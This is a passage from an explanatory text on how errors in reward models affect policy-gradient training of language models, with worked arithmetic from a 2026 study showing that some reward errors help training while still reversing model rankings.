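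These studies show that the advantage exists and can reverse a comparison, but not how quickly it fades as the judges become more different. None of them trained a model against one judge and then compared its rank under a series of increasingly different judges.

### When a wrong reward does no harm

Not every error in a reward makes training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the family of methods that most reinforcement learning for language models uses. In their simplest setting, with one prompt and outputs that share no features, an update pushes output y up or down by an amount proportional to

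(probability of y) × (reward of y − current average reward)

Outputs with below-average rewards therefore become less likely, and it rarely matters if a judge underrates them further, unless one of them is actually the best output. Errors on outputs the model almost never produces also have little effect, because their probability in the formula is close to zero.

Underrating a decent answer can even help training. Suppose a model writes one decent answer 30 per cent of the time, the best answer 1 per cent of the time, and many different bad answers otherwise. Their rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.44. Training pushes each answer up by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the decent answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The decent answer gains so much faster that the best one becomes less likely, and training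 can stall on the decent answer. If the judge wrongly gives the decent answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer has an above-average reward. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect when training a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both let it learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards usually worked. In some cases, though, half credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so neither is always better.

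A reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it will train a language model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured quality with another reward model. Accuracy scores that ignored errors that were probably harmless usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

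An error that helps training can still reverse a ranking. With the true rewards above, a model that always writes the decent answer has a value of 0.8, and one that writes the best answer half the time and a bad one otherwise has a value of 0. A judge that gives the decent answer −1 would score the two models at −1 and 0, so it would rank the much worse model first.
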